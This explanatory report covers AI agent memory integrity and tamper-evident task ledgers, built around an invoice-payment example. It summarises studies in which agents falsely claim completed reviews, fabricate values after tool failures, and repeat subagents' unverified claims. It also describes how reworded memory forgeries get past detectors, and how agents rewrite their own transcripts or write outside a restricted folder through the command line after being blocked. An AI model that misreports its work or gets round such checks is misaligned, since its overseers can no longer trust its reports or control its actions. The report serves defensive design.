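An agent can also write the false note itself, with nobody trying to deceive it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. They gave agents built on twelve recent models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code, and asked them to report what each review had covered. All the files for a job fitted into the model's context window. The scoring was lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had entered the agent's context.

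Even so, the agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it read at least part of every file.

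The rates would probably be lower for a single invoice. Smyth and colleagues designed jobs that demanded thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A closer match to those jobs would be an agent that has to check the bank details on 200 invoices and reports that it has verified them all.

Delegating work to other agents did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment, the researchers required six models to use subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. The agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews left incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. The researchers also cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a subagent handles S1, it could claim that the bank details match, and the main agent could repeat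 the claim, without either having queried the register.

Training may be part of the cause, because a grader that sees only a convincing final report can't tell whether the work was finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and that OpenAI then trained the model to admit failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

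The same problem appears in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted any claim about the work that the agent's records contradict or fail to support, so the figure includes more than overclaiming.

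They also classified 339 claims from cases in which the agent had conceded the point after a user challenged it. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. In another case from the collection, an agent reported that its new version was deployed and healthy. The health check was real, but it had checked the older version, which was still running. The invoice agent would make the same kind of mistake if it counted last month's register lookup as S1 for invoice 4471 when the account number had since changed.

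When an agent saves such a report and reads it back later, the report has the same effect as a FARMA note, but its label correctly names the agent as the author.

### Values that a tool never returned

A false belief can begin even earlier, when a tool fails and the agent supplies an answer anyway. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model request a specific value, such as an account balance, from a tool that always returned an unusable reply. Across 688 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly 14.10% of the time, nearly always by stating a value that the reply could not support. In the remaining dishonest responses, it gave a false reason for having no answer.

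The rate of dishonest responses depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. When the reply was marked as an error, the model never responded dishonestly. When it was marked as a success, the rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for garbled values, 18.6% for outdated or unavailable values and 8.1% for empty results.

For S1, a register that times out is therefore less dangerous than one that reports success but hides the account number, because the second might lead the agent to record a match that nobody has established. These figures come mainly from one older model, and a larger model from the same family labelled the answers. Three other models, which the researchers tested less fully, also fabricated values.

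Sethi and colleagues audited the system prompts of nine production agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Telling the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering reduced the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. They also suggest having the runtime convert empty successes into explicit errors before they reach the model, but they have not tested this. Either measure would keep some false statements out of the agent's notes but would not help once a false note was already there.

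### Three filters against reworded forgeries

These false beliefs all enter the context as text, so one defence is to inspect that text. Rahman and Kim tested three defences that do this, along with their own proposal, which instead checks a record of executed steps. They adapted FARMA's three scenarios so that the agent always chose between performing a safety step and skipping it. Without a defence, the original style of forgery succeeded in all 180 trials on each of three models, but it never succeeded with SENTINEL.

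They then reworded the forgeries to avoid SENTINEL's signals. On GPT-4o, the new versions succeeded in 295 of 300 trials with no defence and in 300 of 300 with SENTINEL. Random variation in the model's output could account for the five extra successes, so they don't show that SENTINEL made the attack more effective.

Rewording also takes little skill. Rahman and Kim gave a language model the list of signals and asked it to write convincing notes that avoided them. Its first note worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The successful notes plainly stated that the source had already been processed, as a genuine log might.

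The table shows how often the reworded forgeries succeeded in a separate round of tests, so the figures differ slightly from those above. The last column gives the share of legitimate skips (those where the step had already run) that each defence allowed.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
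| Anomaly detection | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anomaly detection removes notes that look unlike the agent's ordinary ones. Rahman and Kim measured familiarity by counting shared words, and set the threshold so that genuine notes would pass. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294. These ranges overlap so much that no threshold can separate the two groups.

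Rahman and Kim concede that a detector that compared meanings instead of words might do better, but the original FARMA tests give some reason to doubt this. Karamchandani and colleagues tried a published detector, A-MemGuard, which looks for entries that disagree with the majority. FARMA still succeeded in every trial on the medical-records agent, even when A-MemGuard used a language model as its judge. A simpler version of A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on the shopping agent.

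Signatures fail for a different reason. A signature is a code computed from a note and a secret key. When the agent later reads the note, the runtime can confirm that a holder of the key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. But FARMA's attacker controls a component that is allowed to write to memory, such as a hijacked plugin, so the forged notes carry valid signatures and pass the check.

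An honest agent can produce the same result. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly concludes that it has completed S1 and records this in a note, which the memory component signs. The signature proves that the note came from the agent and is unaltered, but it provides no evidence that anyone queried the register.

Signatures would expose someone who edited the memory database without the key, as in the direct attacks on ElizaOS's stored history. Rahman and Kim did not test that kind of attacker, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well signatures work in general.

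Checking a claim against tool records works better than judging its wording. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in the coding reports with the agent's recorded actions. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

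### Whether stronger models are easier to fool

Rahman and Kim argue that the danger grows as models improve, which they call the capability paradox. Their evidence is that reworded forgeries succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but in only 44% on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The reworded forgeries only imply that the step has taken place, and Rahman and Kim think the weaker model often misses the implication.

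This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer and had almost identical results, although GPT-4o-mini is the weaker of the two. The original, more explicit forgeries worked on all three models every time. The models in both sets of FARMA tests are also old, all dating from 2024.

Newer tests of related failures don't show a consistent link between a model's capability and how often it fails. Smyth and colleagues found that, when a review was incomplete, stronger models in the Claude and GPT-5.6 families were about as likely as weaker ones to misreport it. Sethi and colleagues found more fabrication in smaller models, the reverse of the capability paradox. The reordering attacks worked on three models from 2025, but these came from different developers and don't form a scale from weak to strong. The wide gap between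 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the sleeper-memory tests suggests that a model's training and runtime may matter more than its general ability. Companies therefore have little evidence that a newer model will solve the problem or make it worse.

### When genuine notes look like forgeries

The two research groups also disagree about how much legitimate work SENTINEL disrupts. Karamchandani and colleagues found no false alarms in 326 harmless notes. Rahman and Kim found that SENTINEL blocked 33% of legitimate skips in their main tests and 50% in a small test on a LangChain agent.

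The difference comes largely from the test data. Of the 326 notes, the researchers selected 26 by hand and captured 300 from agents running with a clean memory. Such notes vary in format and rarely contain more than two of the listed phrases, so they score low. Rahman and Kim instead wrote genuine records in three styles, one of which resembled a formal audit log. SENTINEL rejected the audit-log style and accepted the other two, so a third of the records were lost. That figure depends on the mix of styles Rahman and Kim chose, and isn't an estimate of how often SENTINEL would disrupt real work.

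The groups also measured different things, so both results can be correct. Karamchandani and colleagues counted rejected notes, while Rahman and Kim counted the skips an agent could still make, using their own reconstruction of the Reasoning Guard. A company mainly needs to know how its own agent writes its records. An agent in an accounts department may well use standard openings, counts of earlier payments and statements that it found no anomalies, all of which SENTINEL penalizes. If the company relaxed the filter to admit these notes, it would also admit forgeries in the same style.

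Under the rule in the last row of the table, the agent avoids this problem by ignoring its notes and performing the step every time. Rahman and Kim dismiss this option as useless because it allows no legitimate skips. That is too harsh for S1, since repeating the register lookup before every payment takes almost no effort. For S2, the agent would have to ask the finance manager again whenever it lost its place. If it repeated S3, it would pay the supplier twice.

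## Deciding what to keep outside the context window

Where to store information depends on how much damage a false entry could do. Information that decides whether an action is allowed, required or already done belongs in the runtime's external record, which the model cannot write to. An agent drafts, guesses and changes its plans as it works, and most of this needs no protection, so background knowledge, drafts and plans can stay in memory.

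### Sorting the agent's information

A developer can apply this rule in four steps:

1. List the actions that move money, send data out, change outside systems or are hard to undo. For invoice 4471, the main one is S3.
2. Write down what must be true before each of these actions. S3 needs a matching bank account, the finance manager's confirmation and no earlier payment.
3. Go through everything the agent stores and imagine that an attacker wrote it. If a false version could get an action through, remove a required step or cause a repeat, move that item to the record.
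4. For each item in the record, name the event that proves it and the program or person that observes the event. If no program can observe it, a person has to decide.

| Information | Where it belongs | What a false version could do |
|---|---|---|
| The register's reply for this supplier | Ledger | Send $500 to a fraudster |
| The finance manager's answer | Ledger | Skip the human check |
| The payment and its reference number | Ledger | Pay the invoice twice |
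| The rule that every payment needs S2 | Company settings that the agent cannot edit | Remove the human check from every invoice |
| The manager's taste for short messages | Memory | Annoy the manager |
| A draft of the message to her | Memory | Waste a few minutes |
| The agent's plan for the day | Memory | Propose S3 too early, which the gate blocks |

The last row depends on the list in step 1 being complete. In the attacks on browsing agents described earlier, altered plans made the agents send personal data to an outside site. A gate that covers only payments would not stop this kind of transfer.

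Developers tend to think of memory as remembered facts, so a catalogue of state types helps with step 3. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 435 works, divides what a long-running agent carries forward into three layers. The first holds facts, preferences, learned skills, open tasks and conditions that trigger later actions. The second holds the information that governs the first, such as permissions, credentials, sources and expiry dates. The third covers effects the agent has already had on the outside world, such as payments and sent messages. Most of the second and third layers goes straight into the record or the company's settings.

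The first layer needs sorting item by item, because a preference may be harmless or may switch off a check. Ding and colleagues describe each item along six dimensions, two of which are close to the sorting rule: authority (what permits the item to influence an action) and actionability (whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act). Researchers cover authority the least of the six, in 72 of the 435 works, compared with 160 for mutability (how items change).

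### Preferences, summaries and old approvals

Suppose the finance manager tells the agent on a busy afternoon to go ahead and pay a familiar supplier's small invoice. The agent saves a note that she likes it to pay small invoices without asking her. When invoice 4471 arrives a month later, the agent skips S2. Nobody has attacked the agent, and its note is a fair reading of what she said. Ding and colleagues give a similar example, in which a preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

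In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how readily ordinary conversation produces such notes. They ran the OpenClaw agent on four models through 350 simulated conversations. A fifth of these were routine exchanges of 24 turns with no attack, and the rest were the same exchanges with one hostile item inserted. They scored the changes to the agent's stored files for weaker confirmation habits, wider use of tools and less restraint, with higher scores being worse. Routine conversations averaged between 3.90 and 6.66, depending on the model, while the averages over all the conversations ran from 4.35 to 6.42. On two of the four models, the routine conversations scored worse than the overall average. The score measures changes in the stored text and doesn't show how often an agent would go on to skip a confirmation.

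Their defence, StateGuard, has a separate model review each change to the stored files and undo the dangerous ones. It brought the scores close to zero but also rejected many harmless changes. The sorting rule avoids that trade-off for S2. The note can stay in memory because it cannot waive anything. If the manager wants to waive her confirmation, she changes the company's settings under her own login and names the supplier, the maximum amount and an end date.

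A progress summary should stay in the context window, because an agent that resumes work in the morning needs a rough account of its progress. But the summary's statement that S1 and S2 are complete should not affect what the gate allows. The runtime can also generate a list of completed steps from the ledger and place it beside the summary, so that any disagreement appears in the model's context.

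Showing the model an accurate list is not enough. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents projects of linked steps and varied only how the agents received the project's state. The table gives the share of projects that Qwen3-235B completed without error when it did not reason before each turn.

| How the state reached the agent | Projects without error |
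|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% |
| Accurate checklist added to every turn | 55% |
| Direct instruction for the current step | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses violations | 98% |

In one run with the checklist, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the model to repeat it. The model wrote that the checklist already marked the step as done, then carried it out again, which at S3 would have meant paying twice.

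An agent can accurately remember an approval that does not authorise the current payment. It may recall that the manager approved this supplier's invoice in September, but the runtime cannot treat that as approval of invoice 4471. Even an approval of invoice 4471 can go out of date. If the manager approves $500 to one account and the supplier then sends a corrected invoice with another account, her approval no longer covers the payment. The record therefore has to tie each approval to one invoice, one amount and one account.

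The information the manager saw when she approved also matters. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) proposes separate record types for values that code computes, judgements that a model makes and approvals that an authorized person or policy gives. Each approval request includes a snapshot of the context. For S2, this would show whether the manager relied on the register's reply or on the agent's assurance that the details matched. The runtime should copy the result of S1 directly from the ledger into the message.

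### Invoice 4471 as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the states a task can be in and the permitted moves between them. For the invoice, each move needs evidence that the agent cannot produce by writing text.

| From | To | Evidence needed | Who may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Details checked | The register's reply, with the same account number as the invoice | The agent proposes the lookup; the runtime runs it and compares the numbers |
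| Received | On hold | The register's reply, with a different account or no entry | The runtime |
| Details checked | Confirmed | The manager's approval of this invoice, amount and account | The finance manager, under her own login |
| Details checked | On hold | The manager's refusal | The finance manager, under her own login |
| Details checked or Confirmed | Received | A change to the invoice's amount or account | The runtime |
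| Confirmed | Payment sent | Current entries for S1 and S2, and none for S3 | The agent proposes; the runtime sends |
| Payment sent | Paid | The bank's confirmation | The runtime |
| Payment sent | On hold | The bank's definite refusal | The runtime |
| Paid | Filed | The document store's confirmation that it holds the receipt | The agent proposes; the runtime files |
| On hold | Received | A written decision to reopen the invoice | A named accounts employee |

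The agent can propose three of these moves but can't supply the evidence for any of them. If the register times out, no row applies, and the invoice stays in "Received". A hidden instruction in the register's remarks field has no effect on S1, because ordinary code compares two account numbers and ignores the remarks. "Payment sent" is separate from "Paid" because the bank may have moved the money even if its reply never arrives.

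The runtime can work out the current state from the ledger each time instead of storing it as a label that someone could overwrite. Zhang and colleagues describe status in their design as "derived, never asserted", so a step counts as done only if a verified record of its execution exists. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for validating model-generated workflows, the runtime replays a log of accepted changes, leaves out those that later entries have reversed or replaced, and uses only the result to judge the next proposal. The only trace of a rejected proposal is a record of the rejection.

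### Fixed orders and graphs of prerequisites

A fixed order suits work that goes the same way every time, such as paying invoices. A person can read the whole table and check that no path leads to "Paid" without passing through S1 and S2. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, uses this pattern to carry out an approved plan. The agent generates one step at a time, and each step must pass verification and be committed before the next begins. The agent can also stop to ask an engineer and continue from the reply.

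A fixed order of steps is a weakness when the work changes. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) criticizes existing state-machine agents because developers set the structure before a task starts, so it cannot adapt to evidence that appears later. An agent that replans needs a looser structure that specifies only what must come before each step.

Zhang and colleagues use a graph for this purpose:

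G = (V, E, σ, α)

V is the set of steps. E is the set of prerequisites, where (u, v) means that step v requires step u. The function σ gives each step's status, which is to do, blocked, done or cancelled. The set α contains finished steps that the user has authorized the agent to repeat. For invoice 4471, the prerequisites would be:

E = {(S1, S2), (S1, S3), (S2, S3), (S3, S4)}

The graph includes the pair (S1, S3), even though S3 already requires S2 and S2 requires S1, because the graph may change. If an employee removed S2 for a low-value supplier and that pair were missing, the graph would no longer require the bank check before the payment. If the company also wants the agent to match each invoice with a delivery note, it can add a step S5 and the pair (S5, S3). The agent can then do S1 and S5 in either order.

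In these tests, the agent's own model builds the graph from the user's instructions. After a later message, it can revise the graph by cancelling a step, replacing a step's prerequisites or dropping a single prerequisite. That is reasonable when the user is trustworthy and the aim is reliability. But in a payment system, anyone who could get a false message into the context could drop the prerequisite (S1, S3), and the gate would then enforce the wrong graph. The agent should be able to add steps and reorder unconnected ones, but only an authorized employee should be able to remove a prerequisite of S3.

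Code must also be able to decide whether each condition in the graph is met. Zhang and colleagues tried a benchmark in which the agent must recognize from free text that a task has become due. Enforcing a model's judgement on this benchmark made a smaller agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. A condition such as "the supplier seems reliable" is therefore a poor prerequisite for S3.

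### Records that the model writes about itself

A developer might try to meet these requirements with a progress file, or with a "mark as done" tool that writes to a database. The database entry shows only that the model called the tool, although it looks safer than a file because the runtime executes the call and timestamps the entry. The only evidence that anyone queried the register is still the model's claim. Developers can test a design by checking what it would record if the model reported a step as done without doing it. The "mark as done" tool would show S1 as complete, whereas a ledger that the runtime writes when it carries out the lookup would have no entry.

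*PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for keeping agents within a company's policy, falls between the two. A model goes through a graph of requirements. For each one, it quotes the criterion, cites evidence and decides whether the agent has satisfied the requirement. The runtime then converts these decisions into what the documentation calls "code-owned state". The quotations probably make careless errors less likely and easier to find. But the code only stores the model's decisions, so a model that accepts a forged note as evidence would still mark the requirement as satisfied.

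Self-written records can still be useful. In the tests of project agents, the agents did better with an unverified status list they kept themselves than with an accurate checklist supplied from outside, at least when the model did not reason before each turn. Writing the list may keep the model's attention on it. Those tests had no attacker, so the result supports keeping a progress file as an aid to the agent's work but provides little information about the file's value as evidence.

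Even a session's transcript may not be a neutral log, because the agent can sometimes rewrite it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested three widely used coding agents. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite the transcripts of their own sessions. Gemini CLI could not, but only because a filter happened to block the kind of command involved. The researchers also added a forged record to a saved session and resumed it. All three agents checked the record's format but not where it came from, and each loaded it as a message from the user in all eight of its runs.

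These experiments show what the software permits, not how often a model would attempt the forgery. The forgery requires write access to the user's files, which an agent with a command line normally has. If the invoice agent saves its session while it waits for the manager, someone with that access could insert a message confirming the payment, and the agent would read it the next morning as a genuine instruction.

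Moving the ledger to a protected folder may not help. Gemini CLI blocked its file tool from writing outside an assigned folder but left the command line unrestricted. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. A ledger therefore needs a separate service or account, with credentials that no agent process holds. Li and colleagues also call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent.

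### Task ledgers and fact ledgers

Two recent systems take decisions about stored information away from the model, in different ways. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a group of agents for mathematical research built around a task ledger. Each entry has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software maintains the ledger under fixed rules, and the agents that do the mathematics cannot write to it. Only a central Orchestrator, which also chooses the next task, can change an entry, and only under set conditions. This is meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made.

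How much protection an external ledger gives depends on how the system verifies that a task is finished. The evidence is strong for formal proofs, which the Lean 4 compiler accepts or rejects, but proofs in ordinary language are checked by another model. Keeping the ledger outside the context window also lets the system replan safely. After a failure, the Orchestrator can rerun a task, return to an earlier planning stage or try a new approach without changing what the compiler accepts. The team reports solving 11 problems in two months, which is evidence for the system as a whole and not for the ledger in particular.

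*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses how to determine a fact's current value. In its memory system, a model reads each session and proposes facts, and fixed rules determine which value is current. User messages, tool results and code changes have the highest trust, documents come second, and the agent's own messages, which can never set a value, come last. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. Otherwise the system keeps the new value for audit and never shows it to the model.

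This would handle one kind of invoice fraud well. If the register gives one account number and a later invoice gives another, the register's number stands because it is a tool result, which a document like the invoice can't override. But an email that the agent fetches through a tool might also count as a tool result, unless the developer classifies it separately. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong tool result overrides even the user.

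In their tests, the system correctly answered 62 of 67 questions where a document or the agent had contradicted an established value. A model given the full history answered 31 correctly. Overall accuracy was 90.9% for the system and 82.1% for the model, and the lead narrowed to 88.2% against 83.3% on test data set aside during development. The researchers wrote the test data using the same order of trust as the system's policy, so the results show that the system follows the policy, but not that the policy is right.

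A fact ledger would make a poor record of the invoice's steps. The system replaces facts when they change and erases them when the user asks, but later entries can't change the fact that a payment went out. The model that proposes facts can also introduce errors. The system checks that a proposed value appears in the source text, but this check doesn't catch negation, so "bank details not verified" could support the value "verified". Of the system's 47 errors on 512 questions, 20 occurred because a model did not connect the question with the stored fact. If that happened with S3, the invoice would appear unpaid, so the gate should find entries by exact invoice number, without using a model.

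The tests also cover only question answering, not agents carrying out a job. Ding and colleagues find the same gap in most work on task ledgers, which measures whether an agent remembers a task but rarely whether it keeps the task's status correct as circumstances change. An agent could pass a recall test by stating that invoice 4471 has reached S3. A better test would cancel the invoice overnight and check whether the agent still pays it in the morning.

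## Recording a completed step

The runtime code that carries out tool calls should write the ledger entry for S1, because it sends the lookup and receives the reply. In Rahman and Kim's design, this code adds an entry exactly when a safety step runs.

### Who writes an entry, and when

The runtime bases each entry on the reply that arrives on the connection it opened, not on text in the context that looks like a reply. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a defence that admits only memory records with a valid HMAC, and notes that an attacker can bypass it by disguising false content as a tool's output. If the runtime built its ledger from text in the context, a forged register reply would become a forged S1.

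*Epistemic Guard* (2026) places a separate program between the agent and its tools to sign a receipt for every call and response. The receipt distinguishes a call that the program rejected before execution from one that ran and then failed. This distinction matters for S3 because no money has moved if the program rejects a payment for a malformed amount, but money may have moved if the call reached the bank and then failed.

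A lookup needs only one entry, written after the reply, but a payment needs one entry before the call and another after it. If the runtime wrote only afterwards, a crash between the payment and the entry could leave the $500 spent with no record in the ledger. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorizing and auditing local agents, requires a durable record before the action and withholds the action if it cannot save that record. The first entry shows only that the runtime allowed the payment, so the bank's acceptance needs its own entry.

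Keeping the ledger outside the program that runs the agent also makes omissions easier to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, flagged none of them when the program running the agent kept the log, while a log kept outside that program flagged all 28. Chaining protects the entries in a log but can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, so every route to the bank has to pass through the code that writes the ledger.

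Companies that use several agent platforms may struggle to achieve this. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) tested a commercial control system across four kinds of runtime and found about half of the expected receipts (a receipt completeness of 0.516). Some runtimes supplied evidence only after the action, when it was too late to stop it.

### What an entry contains

The entry for S1 needs seven fields besides the codes that protect it.

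| Field | Value for S1 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Look up bank details | Some other call could count as the check |
| Subject | Invoice 4471 | A check for another invoice could count |
| Arguments, or their hash | Supplier's name and the account on the invoice | Nobody could tell which account the runtime checked |
| Result | Match | A lookup that found a different account could count |
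| Step number | 1 | The entry would have no fixed place in the workflow |
| Time | 10:42 on 7 October 2026 | An old check could pass as a recent one |
| Writer | Register connector | Nobody could tell which component supplied the evidence |

Rahman and Kim tested whether the subject field matters by using a genuine check of one data source to justify skipping the check of another. Their full defence blocked the skip, but a simplified version that looked only for the action allowed it.

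Their own entries omit the result and the time. That is enough if all that matters is whether the step ran, but S1 can run without error and show that the invoice has the wrong account, so its entry also needs the result. S2 needs extra fields too. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires an approval receipt to include the approver's identity, the decision and the time.

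A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing hashes in the log and keeping the full content elsewhere. It cites about 48 microseconds of added delay and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained action logs, which comes to about half a megabyte for a thousand events.

Hashing an account number does not reliably hide it, because someone who obtains the log can hash every plausible number and compare the results. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and calls for access controls and limits on how long companies keep the logs.

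### Chaining the entries with a secret key

An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, which nobody without the key can produce. Rahman and Kim include the previous entry's code in each new one:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(actionᵢ, subjectᵢ, stepᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

Here mᵢ is the code for row i, and k is the secret key, which only the runtime holds. The first row has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS instead.

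The ledger for invoice 4471 would look like this. The four-character codes are invented. A real code has 64 characters with the common HMAC-SHA256 method.

| Row | Action | Subject | Step | Result | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up bank details | Invoice 4471 | 1 | Match | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Obtain approval | Invoice 4471 | 2 | Approved | 7c1e | a40b |
| 3 | Send payment | Invoice 4471 | 3 | Permitted | a40b | 19f2 |
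| 4 | Confirm payment | Invoice 4471 | 3 | Accepted by the bank | 19f2 | e683 |
| 5 | File receipt | Invoice 4471 | 4 | Stored | e683 | 3bd7 |

After the lookup, the runtime computes 7c1e from the action, the invoice, the step number and GENESIS. When the manager approves, the runtime computes a40b from row 2's details and 7c1e. It writes row 3 just before it contacts the bank and row 4 when the bank replies. It writes row 5 once the document store confirms that the receipt is stored.

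Suppose someone edits the file to change the subject of row 1 to invoice 4488, so that a forged invoice appears to have passed S1. When the runtime next verifies the ledger, it recomputes the code for the altered row and gets, say, 52d9. The stored code is 7c1e, so verification fails at row 1.

The attacker can't insert the correct code because he lacks the key. Even if he had a valid code for the altered row, row 2 would still give 7c1e as the previous code, so the link would fail. Deleting row 2 would also break the chain, because row 3 refers to a40b. But removing rows from the end leaves a valid shorter chain, so the runtime needs a separate defence against deletion and rollback.

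Rahman and Kim tried writing a forged entry into the ledger without the key. Their defence detected the forgery, but the simplified version, which did not verify the chain, accepted it.

The formula above still has a gap, because it leaves out the result. If the register had returned a different account, an attacker could change "No match" to "Match" and every code would remain valid. The HMAC therefore has to cover every field that later decisions depend on:

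mᵢ = HMACₖ(actionᵢ, subjectᵢ, argumentsᵢ, resultᵢ, stepᵢ, timeᵢ, writerᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

It is easy to leave a field out of a receipt's HMAC by mistake. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) says that changing the number of results recorded in a receipt would invalidate the HMAC, but in the published listing the HMAC doesn't cover that number directly. It does cover a hash of the tool's raw output, so a verifier with the output could recount the results, but one that trusted the stored number could accept an altered receipt.

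The runtime also has to combine the fields unambiguously. If it just joined them, invoice 4471 at step 1 and invoice 447 at step 11 would both become "44711". The AARM specification requires a canonical serialization, a single fixed way of writing out the fields before signing them.

These techniques are much older than LLM agents. Rahman and Kim credit Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping digital documents for linking records, and Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk's 1996 paper for HMAC. They also cite Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 scheme for secure audit logs. That scheme replaces the key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who seizes the machine cannot forge earlier entries. A ledger with one permanent key lacks that protection.

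Some audit logs use a hash chain with no key. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that hashes each event together with the previous hash, and whose verifier reports the position of the first mismatch. This exposes accidental damage and careless edits. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the hashes, and the change will go undetected unless someone has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

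Anyone who can verify an HMAC also holds the key needed to forge it. If outside auditors need to check the ledger, the runtime should use digital signatures instead. It signs entries with a private key, and the auditors verify them with a public key that can't sign new ones. AARM requires receipts that outsiders can verify this way.

### What an intact entry proves

If the ledger is sound, its first row can establish that the runtime queried the register and that the register returned a certain account number. A reader could easily assume the row also proves that the account belongs to the supplier, which the ledger can't establish.

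Suppose a fraudster steals an employee's password and changes the supplier's account in the register. He then sends an invoice with the same false account. The runtime queries the register, finds a match and records it correctly. The ledger now accurately records a false answer, and cryptography cannot reveal the problem. *Actions with Receipts* reports the structural integrity of its receipts separately from whether the evidence supports the claim.

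Accurate records of calls and replies are still useful, because agents often misreport both. Basu's system compares an agent's statements with receipts that the runtime created. In tests on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of them with injected errors, it caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts. It also caught 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing, the error that could make the invoice agent pay twice.

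The reliability of the evidence for the call and the reply also depends on who signs it. An attacker who takes over the runtime and its signing key can write any entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt. The bank would sign hashes of the payment request and its own reply, together with the outcome and the time. It would then encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log.

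A compromised runtime couldn't forge the bank's signature, but Figuera acknowledges that an agent produces no receipt if it never calls the register, that a dishonest service can sign a false receipt, and that services currently have little reason to issue receipts. Even an honest register would sign the false account number in the fraud above, because that is the number it holds.

### Checking the answer itself

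One remedy is for the runtime to read the state back after an action that changes it. After S3, the runtime can query the bank for the payment's status instead of relying on the first reply. After S4, it can fetch the receipt from the document store. This catches an action that returned success without taking effect.

Reading back helps less with S1, which changes no data, because a second query to the corrupted register would return the same false account. Reading back can also miss side effects, because the runtime checks only the records it queries.

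A second source can expose a false answer if it is independent of the first. For a new bank account, the company could check the register against a bank's account-verification service, or call the supplier on a phone number it already had. Calling a number printed on the invoice would add nothing, since the fraudster may have put it there. *Epistemic Guard* raises a related problem with online sources, which may all be copies of one original and so provide no more evidence than a single source.

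Basu uses similar checks where the runtime can't observe an agent's individual tool calls. Fetching each cited web page again caught 78.4% of fabricated URLs, and such checks typically added 200 to 500 milliseconds, a trivial delay for a payment. Deciding what to do when the sources disagree is harder. For a payment, the sensible rule is to put the invoice on hold.

The company can also ask a person, such as the finance manager, who may know that the supplier hasn't changed banks or notice that the invoice is for work nobody ordered. But her approval doesn't prove that the payment is correct, because she might reasonably have relied on the register and repeated its error.

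### Comparing the outcome with what was approved

Even a truthful reply can leave out part of what happened. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid in a database. The update succeeds but sets off a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically after a change. The trigger creates a notification that nobody approved. Reading back the invoice would confirm the payment status but would not reveal the notification.

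Their system, EffectMatch, compares two lists. A contains the changes that the application approved before execution, and E contains the changes that the runtime observed. There are three possible outcomes:

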